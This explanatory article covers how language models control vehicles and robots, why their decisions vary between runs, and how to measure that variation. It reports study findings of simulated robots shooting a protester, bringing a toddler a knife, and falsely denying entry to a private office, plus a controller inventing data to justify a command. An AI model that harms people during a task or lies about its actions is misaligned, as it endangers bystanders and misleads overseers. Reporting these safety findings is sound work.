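# How reliable are reasoning models at controlling vehicles and robots? Inconsistent decisions, few trials and rare collisions

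## How a language model controls a vehicle or robot

A language model controls a vehicle or robot through software that repeatedly sends it observations, such as camera frames or speed readings, and converts the text it writes into motion. For decades, engineers have automated cars, drones and robot arms with hand-written control laws, route planners and, more recently, neural networks trained on recordings of driving or of robots at work. The newer approach uses a general-purpose model, the same kind that answers questions and writes software, which probably had no special training for the machine it controls. Many of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they give an answer or a command. This helps with hard problems but takes time, and a car keeps moving while the model reasons.

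### The control loop

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple loop for controlling a drone. The drone's forward camera captures a frame. A program puts the frame into a prompt with the user's instruction (such as "go to the black chair"), the previous five actions and a fixed text that defines four permitted actions: fly toward a point in the image, rotate, pause to think, or declare arrival. The model outputs one of these actions. A rule-based program converts it into a setpoint, which is a target for the flight software, and the flight software controls the motors to reach it. The camera then captures another frame, and the loop repeats.

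The harness is the software around the model: the prompt, the tools, the camera feed, the memory of past actions and the translation of the model's output into setpoints. The model and harness together make up the controller, so a test measures how well the two work together. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a cursor it could move over the gripper camera's image to look up the object and distance at that point. With the same model and arm, the success rate on ten simulated kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

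In a car, more layers of control software sit between the model and the hardware. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) connected general-purpose models to a 2022 Toyota Corolla through three functions. The first returns camera frames, speed and measured steering, the second sets the car in motion, and the third brakes. When a model requests 30% steering to the right, onboard software converts the percentage into a steering-wheel angle, then into a curvature, and then into a limited torque on the steering. A separate loop tracks the requested speed.

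The observations can also be numbers. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the target, current and outside temperatures of a small greenhouse box and had it set the heater and the fan. With only a prompt, the model kept the temperature reasonably close to the target. Another version could also look up past records. In one run the lookup failed, and the model invented a command that set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan, the box's main means of cooling, even though the box had to warm by 2.6 degrees. Its explanation cited historical data that it had never received.

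Latency is the time from an observation to when the resulting command takes effect. It includes the time taken by the model's reasoning, the network connection and any processing by the harness. Most current models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and higher effort usually increases latency.

### Why control differs from answering a question

Control is continuous when the commanded quantity is graded (an angle, a speed, a force), commands follow one another, and errors carry over into later states. A wrong answer to a history question doesn't affect the next question, but a car that points five degrees off its lane is 44 centimetres to the side after five metres. The next frame shows the lane from that new position, so the command that would have been right a moment earlier is now wrong.

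One command can also affect the next through the machine's physical state. On the Corolla, Ramabadran and colleagues measured a median of 4.0 seconds for the wheel to reach 90% of a steering change from a standstill, against 1.9 seconds when the car was already rolling. A command that lets the car stop therefore slows its response to the next steering command. Gao, Gautam and colleagues note in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, that a failed attempt may leave a robot arm in a state from which it cannot continue its plan.

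Good temperature control in the greenhouse is weak evidence about driving, because temperature overshoots partly correct themselves. The fan removes heat in proportion to how much warmer the greenhouse is than the air outside, so a larger overshoot shrinks faster. In driving, only the next command can bring a badly aimed car back into its lane.

### What the model writes, and what it leaves to other software

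A model can command steering and speed directly. In *DrivingBench*, the model gives a direction, a steering percentage, a speed between 0.5 and 3.5 metres per second and a duration between 5 and 60 seconds. Conventional software only carries out these commands.

An outside computer can also send lower-level commands. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, the manual page on how such a computer can fly a drone that runs the PX4 autopilot, lists the levels from highest to lowest: position, velocity, acceleration, attitude, rotation rate, thrust and torque, and motors. Each step down removes a layer of software that would otherwise keep the aircraft stable. Language models are far too slow for the lowest levels. According to Berman and colleagues, controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but models without reasoning produced only one every two and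 a half to five seconds. The researchers therefore had to pause the simulator between calls to test the skill.

While the control software follows a short acceleration plan, the model has a little time to work out the next one. For example, a car moving at 1 metre per second might receive the values 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −1 metres per second squared, each for half a second, which would speed it up to 1.5 metres per second and then return it to 1. The car must still be physically able to follow these values. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *When control meets large language models* that tasks with physical systems require mathematical precision and physical feasibility, among other things, and that the model's high-level reasoning has to fit the low-level controllers.

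Some systems have the language model choose from a fixed menu of actions. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents sixteen options for moving through a simulated city: seven moves of one to four metres, six turns and three waits. For road driving, *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) pairs a language model with five planners, including one for lane keeping and one for left lane changes. Once the model has picked a behaviour, its planner computes the best trajectory over the next short stretch, recomputes it at every step, and passes it to a regulator that corrects small deviations. The argument for this design is that a probabilistic text generator should never write safety-critical numbers. That is reasonable, but the language model still chooses when to change lanes, and the planner can only make the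 change smooth.

With a geometric path, the model marks a route and tracking software follows it. Ramabadran and colleagues first tried paths made of waypoints in metres, lines drawn on the camera image and chains of curves, but abandoned them. Each path started from the car's position in the frame the model received, and the car had moved by the time the path arrived. In one development run, the car rolled 2.4 metres while the model planned, and the harness rejected a good turn because the car no longer matched the start of the path. They eventually chose steering percentages, partly because the car reports its measured steering on the same scale, so a model can compare the steering it requested with the steering it got.

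A model can write a control program once, and the program then reads sensors and issues commands without the model, at whatever rate the machine needs. Several of the models that Berman and colleagues tested could keep a simulated four-legged robot balanced this way for nearly two seconds, the length of the test, though many could not do it by commanding the joints directly. Writing code is also slow, so TypeFly, a drone system covered by the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), restricts the model to a small language of commands such as "move" and "rotate", which brings the writing time below half a second.

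### General-purpose models and robot-trained ones

Like a general-purpose model, a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and an instruction and puts out movements. A VLA has learned from recordings of robots in action to produce motions directly, whereas a general-purpose model has learned mostly from text and images and must express a movement in words, numbers or code. VLAs tend to be quick but narrow in what they can do. Further training can shift a model from one type toward the other. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on synthetic drone actions and raised its success rate from 0% to 31%.

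Many systems use both, with the general-purpose model telling the trained policy what to do. It is unclear whether this helps. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instruct a policy trained on 40 demonstrations per task. Together, the two succeeded in 52 of 80 trials, compared with 41 for the policy alone. Berman and colleagues found the opposite on a standard set of 40 tasks, where the VLA did better alone than under the supervision of any general-purpose model they tested. Those models could rewrite each movement, and Mythos Preview did so more often than was warranted. Astra could only give instructions in language, which may partly explain the different results, though the models and tasks also differed.

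### Between two commands

A model that answers every few seconds leaves long gaps between commands, so the system needs a rule, set in advance, for what the machine does in them. The simplest rule is to hold the last command. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in networked control, treats this as the normal case, and the last command also stays in force when a call to the model fails. A second rule lets each new command replace the one still running, and a third makes commands expire. The Corolla combines the second and third rules. A new command takes over at once, and the car brakes if the current command expires before a new one arrives.

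Robot software has long let commands expire for safety, but the time limits are much too short for language models to meet. In ROS, a widely used robot software framework, the standard controller for two-wheeled robots treats a velocity command as stale after half a second by default, and ROS lists an automatic stop after such a time-out among its features. PX4 requires the outside computer to signal twice a second that it is still running, and otherwise lands the drone or takes another emergency action. If the model is slow, the harness has to send these signals itself. The safeguard then detects a crashed harness, but a model can be stuck for a minute without being detected unless the harness has its own time limit.

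Replanning means choosing a new command or plan from a new observation. An open-loop plan is instead carried through without replanning. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) includes a prompt for generating every action from the current state to the end of the task in a single response. Berman and colleagues tested a similar approach on a simulated walking robot, with a map and no camera. Models learned to navigate a short L-shaped hallway after some practice. On a longer course, neither of the two models tested completed a trial, even with twenty practice runs.

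People can easily overstate how often a controller replans. For example, a car might travel at a steady 1 metre per second and receive a command every five seconds, with each command lasting eight seconds unless another replaces it. The camera takes a frame whenever a command takes effect, and the next command is based on that frame. A bend to the right begins at 12 metres.

| Time | Distance | What happens |
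|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Camera takes frame A; the car is rolling straight ahead |
| 5 s | 5 m | Command from frame A takes effect: straight on. Camera takes frame B |
| 10 s | 10 m | Command from frame B takes effect: steer right. Camera takes frame C, which shows no turn yet |
| 15 s | 15 m | Command from frame C takes effect. Camera takes frame D, the first to show the turn |
| 20 s | 20 m | Command from frame D takes effect |

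If the steering at 10 metres was too weak, the first command that can take the result into account arrives at 20 metres. The car therefore drives for ten seconds, twice the interval between commands, before it can correct the error. If the call due at 15 seconds fails, a car that holds its last command keeps turning right until 20 seconds, while one that follows the expiry rule brakes at 18 seconds. These distances are realistic for today's models. When Astra drove the Corolla, the car typically covered about four metres between the frame and the command.

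Many driving systems hide how slowly the language model responds. According to *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), publicly available driving agents that call a language model while driving either slow the simulator down or replay old commands between calls.

### The model as a slow supervisor

Control engineers prefer to place the language model above a fast, conventional inner controller, as Du and Chan do. The language model adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while the inner controller keeps the machine stable. The inner controller's output is u(t) = κ(x(t); θ), where x(t) is the current state and θ is the set of parameters that the language model last supplied. This θ equals an ideal value θ* plus an error δ. If the inner controller responds smoothly to its parameters, its output differs from the output under θ* by at most a constant times the size of δ, and the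 machine stays within a band around its intended behaviour. The band widens as the errors grow and as the language model updates θ less often.

The survey offers this as a design template, without a theorem to support it, and calls the missing stability proofs the central open problem of the field. Du and Chan assume only that large values of the error δ have some limited probability, which may fall slowly as the error grows, and they note that the same prompt can produce different outputs. A supervisor that chooses left when right was correct makes an error about as large as the available options allow, so a bound proportional to that error gives little assurance, and the frequency of such errors has to be measured.

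### What averages leave open

By late 2026, general-purpose models can control vehicles and robots well enough to complete some tasks. Park and colleagues tested ten models on simulated single-drone missions, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed 64% of them. Kim and colleagues gave Astra five human demonstrations and had it control a real robot arm directly. It stacked cups in eight of ten attempts but closed a lid in only two of ten. Astra was also the only one of four models to finish the *DrivingBench* course.

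A scenario is a starting situation that testers can set up again, such as a course, a room or a traffic scene, and a run is one pass through it. Park's 64% comes from 80 scenarios with two runs each. An independent trial is a run that shares no conversation, notes or memory with the others. The Corolla attempts were not independent, since each model made up to three of them in a single chat. Sharing context can greatly affect results. When Kim and colleagues let Astra keep its context from one success to the next, its second success at closing the lid took less than half as long as its first.

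Even when trials are independent, an average success rate doesn't show whether failures are predictable, which is what an operator most wants to know. Suppose two drones each complete half their missions across 80 scenarios. If one always succeeds in the same 40 and fails in the other 40, its operator can identify the scenarios where it fails and avoid them. If the other has an even chance in all 80, it can fail anywhere, including on a route it flew perfectly the day before. A drone or vehicle can also complete a mission unsafely. In *RT-Safe*, the agents reached their destination in 94% of runs, but they did so without a collision, a hazard or a traffic violation in fewer than 1%.

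## What counts as an inconsistent decision

A drone may complete a route on Monday and crash on it on Tuesday because the model made a different choice, or because it made the same choice in a stronger wind. People call both cases inconsistent. The word covers at least four different problems, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

A controller's decisions are inconsistent when it makes different choices in the same situation. Strictly, the situation is the same only if the model receives identical input, including the prompt, the camera frame and the record of earlier actions. When researchers repeat a closed-loop run, only the first decision meets this standard, because a slightly different first command changes the next camera frame. To test a later decision, they have to save its exact input from one run and send it to the model many times.

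Run-to-run variation means repeated runs of the same scenario end differently. Sensitivity to irrelevant changes means the model's choice depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the prompt lists the options. A reasoning-command mismatch means the model's written reasoning supports one action but its command carries out another.

Each of these can occur alone. A car might pass a parked van on the left in some runs and on the right in others, but always safely, so only its decisions vary. A robot arm might drop a wet cup in one run out of five even though it makes exactly the same movements each time. Another controller might always pass the van on whichever side the prompt mentions first. Repeating either version of the prompt gives identical, safe results, so only a test that swaps the order reveals the sensitivity. Finally, a model might write in every run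 that the car must stop for a red light, yet always command it to creep forward. Comparing runs would not expose this mismatch because the behaviour is the same each time.

Reasoning that matches the command can still be wrong, as it was when the greenhouse controller justified its heater setting with invented records.

### An obstacle with two safe sides

For a vehicle on its own, variation is harmless if every option the controller might choose is safe and the controller sticks to its choice. Suppose a car is approaching a crate in the middle of a wide, empty road, with room to pass on either side and time for four more commands before it gets there. One controller picks a side at the first command, with even odds, and keeps to it. Over many runs, the car goes left about half the time, which is as inconsistent as a choice between two options can be, but it never hits the crate.

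Another controller picks a new side at each of the four steps, also with even odds. It stays on one side throughout only if the three later choices all match the first, which has a probability of (1/2)³, or 12.5%. In the other 87.5% of runs, the car swerves at least once. An early swerve may do no harm, but a late one can leave the car pointing at the crate.

At any single step, both controllers choose left exactly half the time, so statistics computed from a single step can't distinguish the safe controller from the dangerous one. A tester needs to know the chance that the controller switches sides between one step and the next. Even a 5% chance at each of the three later steps means that 14% of runs include a swerve.

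Averaging a model's answers, as engineers often do with noisy values, can cause a collision here. If half of the answers are to steer 20% left and half are to steer 20% right, the average is to drive straight into the crate. A majority vote picks one side, but the next vote may pick the other, so the controller still needs a record of its earlier choices. The harness can provide one by listing recent actions in the prompt, as the drone system of Park and colleagues does.

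Small differences that are safe for one car can disturb a whole line of traffic. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) simulated 22 cars on a 230-metre ring road. A language model, GLM-4-Flash, drove each car by raising or lowering its target speed every half second, and separate software prevented collisions. Of the models' 13,200 decisions in the main run, 44% were to keep steady, 53% to adjust speed and 3% to adjust the gap to the car ahead. Qi and Guan report the same pattern when they repeated the simulation with two other sets of random draws.

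The drivers were very consistent by those shares, but their commands were continuous, and the sizes of the speed changes kept differing from car to car. These differences built up into stop-and-go waves like those that human drivers produce. Late in the run, the cars' speeds had a standard deviation of 2.12 metres per second. When Qi and Guan replaced the language models with an ordinary car-following formula plus random noise, the standard deviation stayed below 0.3. At the highest traffic density they tried, waves appeared once language models drove five of the 22 cars (about 23%). At the lowest density, waves never appeared.

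This is good evidence that stable overall shares can hide important variation, but weaker evidence that the model decides inconsistently. The 22 cars had different gaps and speeds at any given moment, so many of the differences may have been reasonable responses to different situations. Varying the randomness of the model's sampling changed the effect by only about 8%, which fits that explanation.

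### Measuring agreement and spread

For a choice among K options, let pₖ be the probability that the controller picks option k when it receives a fixed input. Agreement is the probability that two independent repeats give the same choice:

R = Σ pₖ²

The probability that two repeats of the same decision match ranges from 1/K, when all K options are equally likely, to 1, when the controller always picks the same option. If a tester runs n repeats and the controller picks option k cₖ times, the tester can estimate this probability as the share of pairs of repeats that match, Σ cₖ(cₖ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

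Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is, in bits:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

It is 0 when the controller always makes the same choice and log₂ K when all options are equally likely. With two options, the measures take these values:

| Chance of choosing one option | Agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 70% (or 30%) | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 90% (or 10%) | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 99.9% (or 0.1%) | 0.998 | 0.01 |

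Neither measure depends on what the options are, so a car that stops at 70% of red lights gets the same score as one that stops at 30%. Both measures also make rare dangerous choices look negligible. A controller that picks a dangerous option once in a thousand decisions has an agreement of 0.998, but if it makes ten decisions per run, about 1% of its runs will include the dangerous choice.

Agreement is of little use for continuous commands. A good driver might steer 30% right in one run and 31% in the next, and exact matching would count this as a disagreement. The usual measure is the standard deviation,

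s = √[ Σ (uᵢ − ū)² / (n − 1) ]

where uᵢ is the command in repeat i and ū is the average command. Whether a given s is acceptable depends on how much room the machine has. A heading error of five degrees hardly matters in an empty car park and matters a great deal in a narrow lane.

The standard deviation also doesn't show how the commands are distributed. In the crate example, if half the steering commands are 20% left and half are 20% right, the average is zero and the standard deviation is about 20%. Commands scattered in a single cluster around straight ahead can have the same average and standard deviation, but many more of them lead into the crate. A plot of the individual commands shows the difference.

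### The chance that every run succeeds

An operator who sends a robot on the same errand every day wants to know how often it will succeed every time. If a scenario has success probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that all k runs succeed is pᵏ. For N scenarios with success probabilities pᵢ, the average chance is

(1/N) Σ pᵢᵏ

If a controller succeeds in 90% of runs and every scenario is equally hard, the chance that it succeeds in all eight runs of a scenario is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always succeeds in half of the scenarios and succeeds 80% of the time in the other half, the average is still 90%, but the chance of eight successes rises to (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. If it always succeeds in nine scenarios out of ten and always fails in the tenth, the chance is 90%. A 90% success rate is therefore compatible with any chance of eight successes from 43% to 90%, and the chance is lowest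 when all scenarios are equally hard.

The gap widens at lower success rates. Of the two drones that each complete half of their missions, the one that fails predictably has a 50% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a randomly chosen scenario, while the one with even odds in every scenario has a 0.4% chance.

To calculate any of this, testers have to run each scenario more than once, and many benchmarks don't. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, with one scored run in each of ten different scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs. Difficulty clearly explains part of that result, since Astra succeeded in all 30 runs of three tasks (playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart), while no model got any laundry into the washing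 machine. On the tasks where Astra had mixed results, nobody can tell whether the failed scenes were harder or whether Astra would have succeeded on a second attempt. All ten runs of a task also started from the same notes, which the model had written during five practice runs. One bad note could have spoiled all ten, so they don't count as independent trials.

### Robots that sometimes do something terrible

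Two experiments from late 2026 repeated the same scenes often enough to show large run-to-run variation. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (2026), Kezin, hronir and Chua had five models control a simulated delivery robot whose only task was to deliver a package. The models received a camera frame at each step and had several tools, including a gun. In one scene, a protester blocked the warehouse entrance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had the robot shoot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continue the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had the robot shoot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. The other three models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra) never shot anyone.

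If each run counts as either a shooting or not, the protester scene has an agreement of 0.57, close to the minimum of 0.5. A model that shot the protester in all 30 runs would have scored 1, so agreement doesn't measure safety. Because Gemini's runs were split almost evenly, a few runs without a shooting are weak evidence of how it will act next. The attacker scene is harder to judge because some people would defend shooting a man to stop a beating. Whichever choice is right, an operator can't tell in advance which one Gemini will make.

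Firing a gun is a discrete action, and Kezin and colleagues counted it over whole runs. The robot may have reached the protester from different angles or after different moves, so the count mixes inconsistent decisions with differences in what the model saw. Researchers could separate the two by saving the last frame and history before a shot and sending them to the model 30 times.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when responding to text descriptions of the situations, but did much worse when controlling a simulated robot in them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. At that rate, the chance that it would never bring the knife in eight runs is only about 6%.

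The contrast between text and simulation may reflect poor perception as well as sensitivity to an irrelevant change. A knife is equally dangerous in both, but the camera version is harder to understand, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the models often failed to make sense of their surroundings. Making a model's choices more repeatable wouldn't help if it doesn't recognise the knife. The researchers also designed the scenes to bring out failures, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a home.

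In another of their scenarios, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. This differs from a reasoning-command mismatch because the false statement came after the action. It still matters for testing because anyone who relied on the robot's own account would have missed most of these entries. Like the shootings, the denials were counted as yes-or-no events, so neither count shows how much a graded command such as speed or grip force varies between runs.

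### Changes that shouldn't matter

To measure sensitivity to an irrelevant change, a tester compares the probabilities before the change, pₖ, with the probabilities after it, qₖ. The total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

and the flip rate is the share of irrelevant changes after which a different option becomes the most likely one. If reordering the prompt moves a controller from 90% left to 60% left, the distance is 0.3, and the flip rate is zero because left is still the favourite. A controller that guesses at random scores zero on both, since reordering has no effect on a guess. These measures are therefore only informative alongside agreement.

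In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about images of traffic, with four options each. They repeated each question with the options in a new order and gave credit only if the model was right every time. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 76.2% in a single round to 66.1% over all rounds. The accuracy of CogVLM, an older open model, fell from 53.1% to 29.3%.

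GPT-4o's drop is smaller than it may seem. If every question had been equally hard for the model, requiring a correct answer in both rounds would have reduced its score from 76.2% to 58%. So its errors must have been concentrated in certain questions, as with the drone that always fails in the same places.

The cause of the drops is less clear. Chang and colleagues attribute them to the changed order in one passage and largely to random guessing in another. Their test can't separate the two, because each round both reorders the options and draws a new answer. Repeating the questions with the options in a fixed order would show how much of the drop occurs without reordering. The models also answered questions rather than drove, so the results cover only discrete choices that didn't affect the next frame.

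Evidence on continuous commands comes from Alpamayo R1, an Nvidia model that writes an explanation and then plans a trajectory. Researchers ran it on 1,996 driving scenarios under eight disturbances: four strengths of image noise, two extremes of lighting and two levels of fog. The planned trajectory moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed after a disturbance, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same.

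A changed explanation could therefore be a warning sign. When results were averaged by type of disturbance, the correlation between changed explanations and changed trajectories was 0.99, but that figure compares only a handful of averages. Across individual cases it was 0.53, so changes in the explanation account for only about 28% of the variation in how far the trajectory moved. Some disturbances, such as thick fog, should also change how a car drives. A controller that ignored the fog instead of slowing down would score better on consistency but drive worse.

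### Whether the reasoning drives the car

A changed explanation and a changed trajectory might both result from the same bad image. To find out whether the reasoning itself affects the driving, researchers have to change the reasoning and keep everything else fixed. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with three driving models that plan continuous trajectories. They replaced the text a model had written with their own and measured how the planned trajectory changed. As a check, they also replaced the text with an exact copy of itself, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

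Reasoning text affected the plans of one model, ORION, but apparently not through its meaning. ORION's stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down did match its actual plan in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Nguyen and colleagues then took reasoning that had accompanied braking and inserted it on an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% of steps and 0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.85 metres).

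Alpamayo v1.5, a later version of the Nvidia model, matched its stated intentions less often. With a parked car blocking the road 10 to 20 metres ahead, the match rate was only 13%. Yet the meaning of inserted text still affected its plans. It planned to travel a shorter distance after text about a pedestrian or a stopped car, and a longer distance after an instruction to accelerate. When the researchers kept inserting text about a nonexistent stopped car, Alpamayo travelled 20.1 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds. On another empty road, it got stuck in all four trials because its reasoning included obstacles that didn't exist. When the researchers inserted an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time.

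So the model whose reasoning better matched its actions was the one whose reasoning affected them less. Part of Alpamayo's poor match comes from timing, because the car slowed down early and the text still called for braking when the car was already crawling. The effect sizes for Alpamayo are probably too high, since the simulator's images differed from the real footage it was trained on. Even so, the experiment shows that a good match doesn't prove the reasoning controls the car. The reasoning can also make a model look like a worse driver than it is. Nguyen and colleagues note that Alpamayo's text sometimes switches between turning left and turning right from one step to the next, although the model drives well overall.

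All three models were trained for driving. A general-purpose model that writes its command as text may rely more on its reasoning, but it can still correctly diagnose an error and then repeat it.

### Can a random policy be the right one?

Low agreement between runs is not in itself a defect, because some controllers should be unpredictable. If a patrol drone flies the same route at the same time every night, a burglar can learn when to come. Against an opponent who is watching, the best strategy is often to choose at random with carefully set probabilities. Randomness also breaks ties. If two identical robots meet head-on in a corridor and both follow the rule "move toward the window", they will block each other forever. If each picks a side at random, every attempt has a 50% chance of success, and they get past each other within four attempts 94% of the time.

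A shared rule works even better where one exists. If both robots keep to their own right, they pass at the first attempt. A lone vehicle that can see everything relevant gains nothing from randomness, because a standard result in the mathematics of sequential decisions shows that some policy without randomness does at least as well as every random one. A robot with no memory is an exception, because a random move can free it from a corner where it would otherwise repeat the same failed move, though giving it a memory would usually help more. The argument for randomness is strong for patrols and standoffs but weak for ordinary driving.

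An operator who does want a random policy has to defend it in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In situation s, the chance of harm is

Σₐ π(a|s) h(s,a)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the controller chooses action a, and h(s,a) is the probability that this action leads to harm. The operator has to show that the total stays below an acceptable limit. That requires evidence about every action that the controller might plausibly choose, including those that never came up in testing. For the crate, the operator would have to show that both sides are clear and that the car keeps to the side it picks.

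The odds also need a justification. A harness could use a random number generator to pick a side once per obstacle and record the result, so that investigators could replay the run after an accident. A language model's choices also vary, but nobody designed that variation or decided that, for example, 70% was the right frequency for shooting a protester. The odds may also shift when someone rewords the prompt.

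## Why the same controller acts differently each time

### Random choice of tokens

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. With scores zᵢ, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model has to write "left" or "right", and "left" scores one point higher. It writes "left" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and more than 99.99% at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

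A reasoning model may sample thousands of tokens before it outputs a command. Most of these random choices make no difference, but a few redirect the reasoning. If the model happens to mention a cyclist in its second sentence, the rest of its reasoning will probably be about the cyclist. In another run on the same camera frame, it may reason about a parked van instead.

Testers who run the model on their own hardware can remove this source of variation by setting the temperature to zero or reusing the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Testers of a hosted model can do this only if the provider offers those settings. Removing the variation helps with debugging but makes a safety test misleading, because the test then covers only one of the many random draws a deployed vehicle will make. For safety tests, it is usually better to keep the temperature that the vehicle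 will use and average over many runs.

### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Even at a temperature of zero, where identical input should produce identical text, a model's output often varies. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

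The cause is rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

Every token score comes from very long sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the programs that run on its graphics chips (GPUs) split up the sums differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. With one request in the batch, two processors on the chip share its sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor handles whole requests and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. The scores behind a steering command can therefore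 depend on how many other requests are in the batch.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model would give the same output each time if the whole batch of requests it processed were identical. The lab rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because processors finish in an unpredictable order, since a GPU that repeats the same multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

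Rounding errors are tiny and change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model running in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In one run, "know" was more probable than "have", at 49.75% to 43.91%, while in another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two runs then had different text to continue, so no further rounding error was needed to make them diverge.

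Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how soon a model's answers to the same request diverge. They sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then sent them again under normal load, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, most answers differed again almost immediately.

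Long reasoning is more likely to vary between runs because it contains more near-ties, where two tokens score almost equally and rounding can flip the choice. If the chance of a flip were one in a thousand per token, a 20-token command would change in 2% of runs, while 2,000 tokens of reasoning would change in 86%. Yuan and colleagues found a similar contrast when they ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a 30-question mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. The length of its answers varied by about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211, partly because the reasoning model could write up to 32,768 tokens and the ordinary one only 2,048. Longer answers take more time to generate, so rounding alone can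 change how long a command takes to reach a vehicle.

### Making a server repeatable

One remedy is to calculate with more digits. When Yuan and colleagues switched to 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared, but the model used more memory and ran more slowly. Another is batch-invariant inference, in which the GPU programs always split a sum in the same way, whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used this method, all 1,000 of its texts were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

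Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang built on the lab's work. These modes can slow output. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once, requiring determinism for just one cut output from 931 tokens a second to 415. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

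Both groups offer more efficient methods. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries, which produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant programs. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, recheck it in blocks of a fixed size, and go back to the last matching token if the check fails. More than half of their requests needed no rollback, but a rollback would delay a moving vehicle's command.

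Some of these "deterministic" modes also fail to reproduce the same scores every time. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared token scores bit by bit. With a Llama model, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison. With a Gemma model, all four deterministic set-ups they tried in vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches in every kind of test, including one in which the server reused stored calculations from an earlier request. A vehicle's harness may trigger this reuse because it sends the same long instructions with every frame. The researchers' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change a token, but it shows that one could change. Even the guarantee proved by Zhao and colleagues holds only while the hardware, software version and number format stay the same.

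A tester with an open model and a private server can remove most of the variation caused by batch size. A tester who calls a hosted model normally can't see the batch size and can only average over its effects. Determinism in a real vehicle mostly helps investigators, who can replay a crash from its recorded inputs. It does little to make driving more consistent, because a real camera never delivers exactly the same frame twice.

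### Unannounced changes to the model or harness

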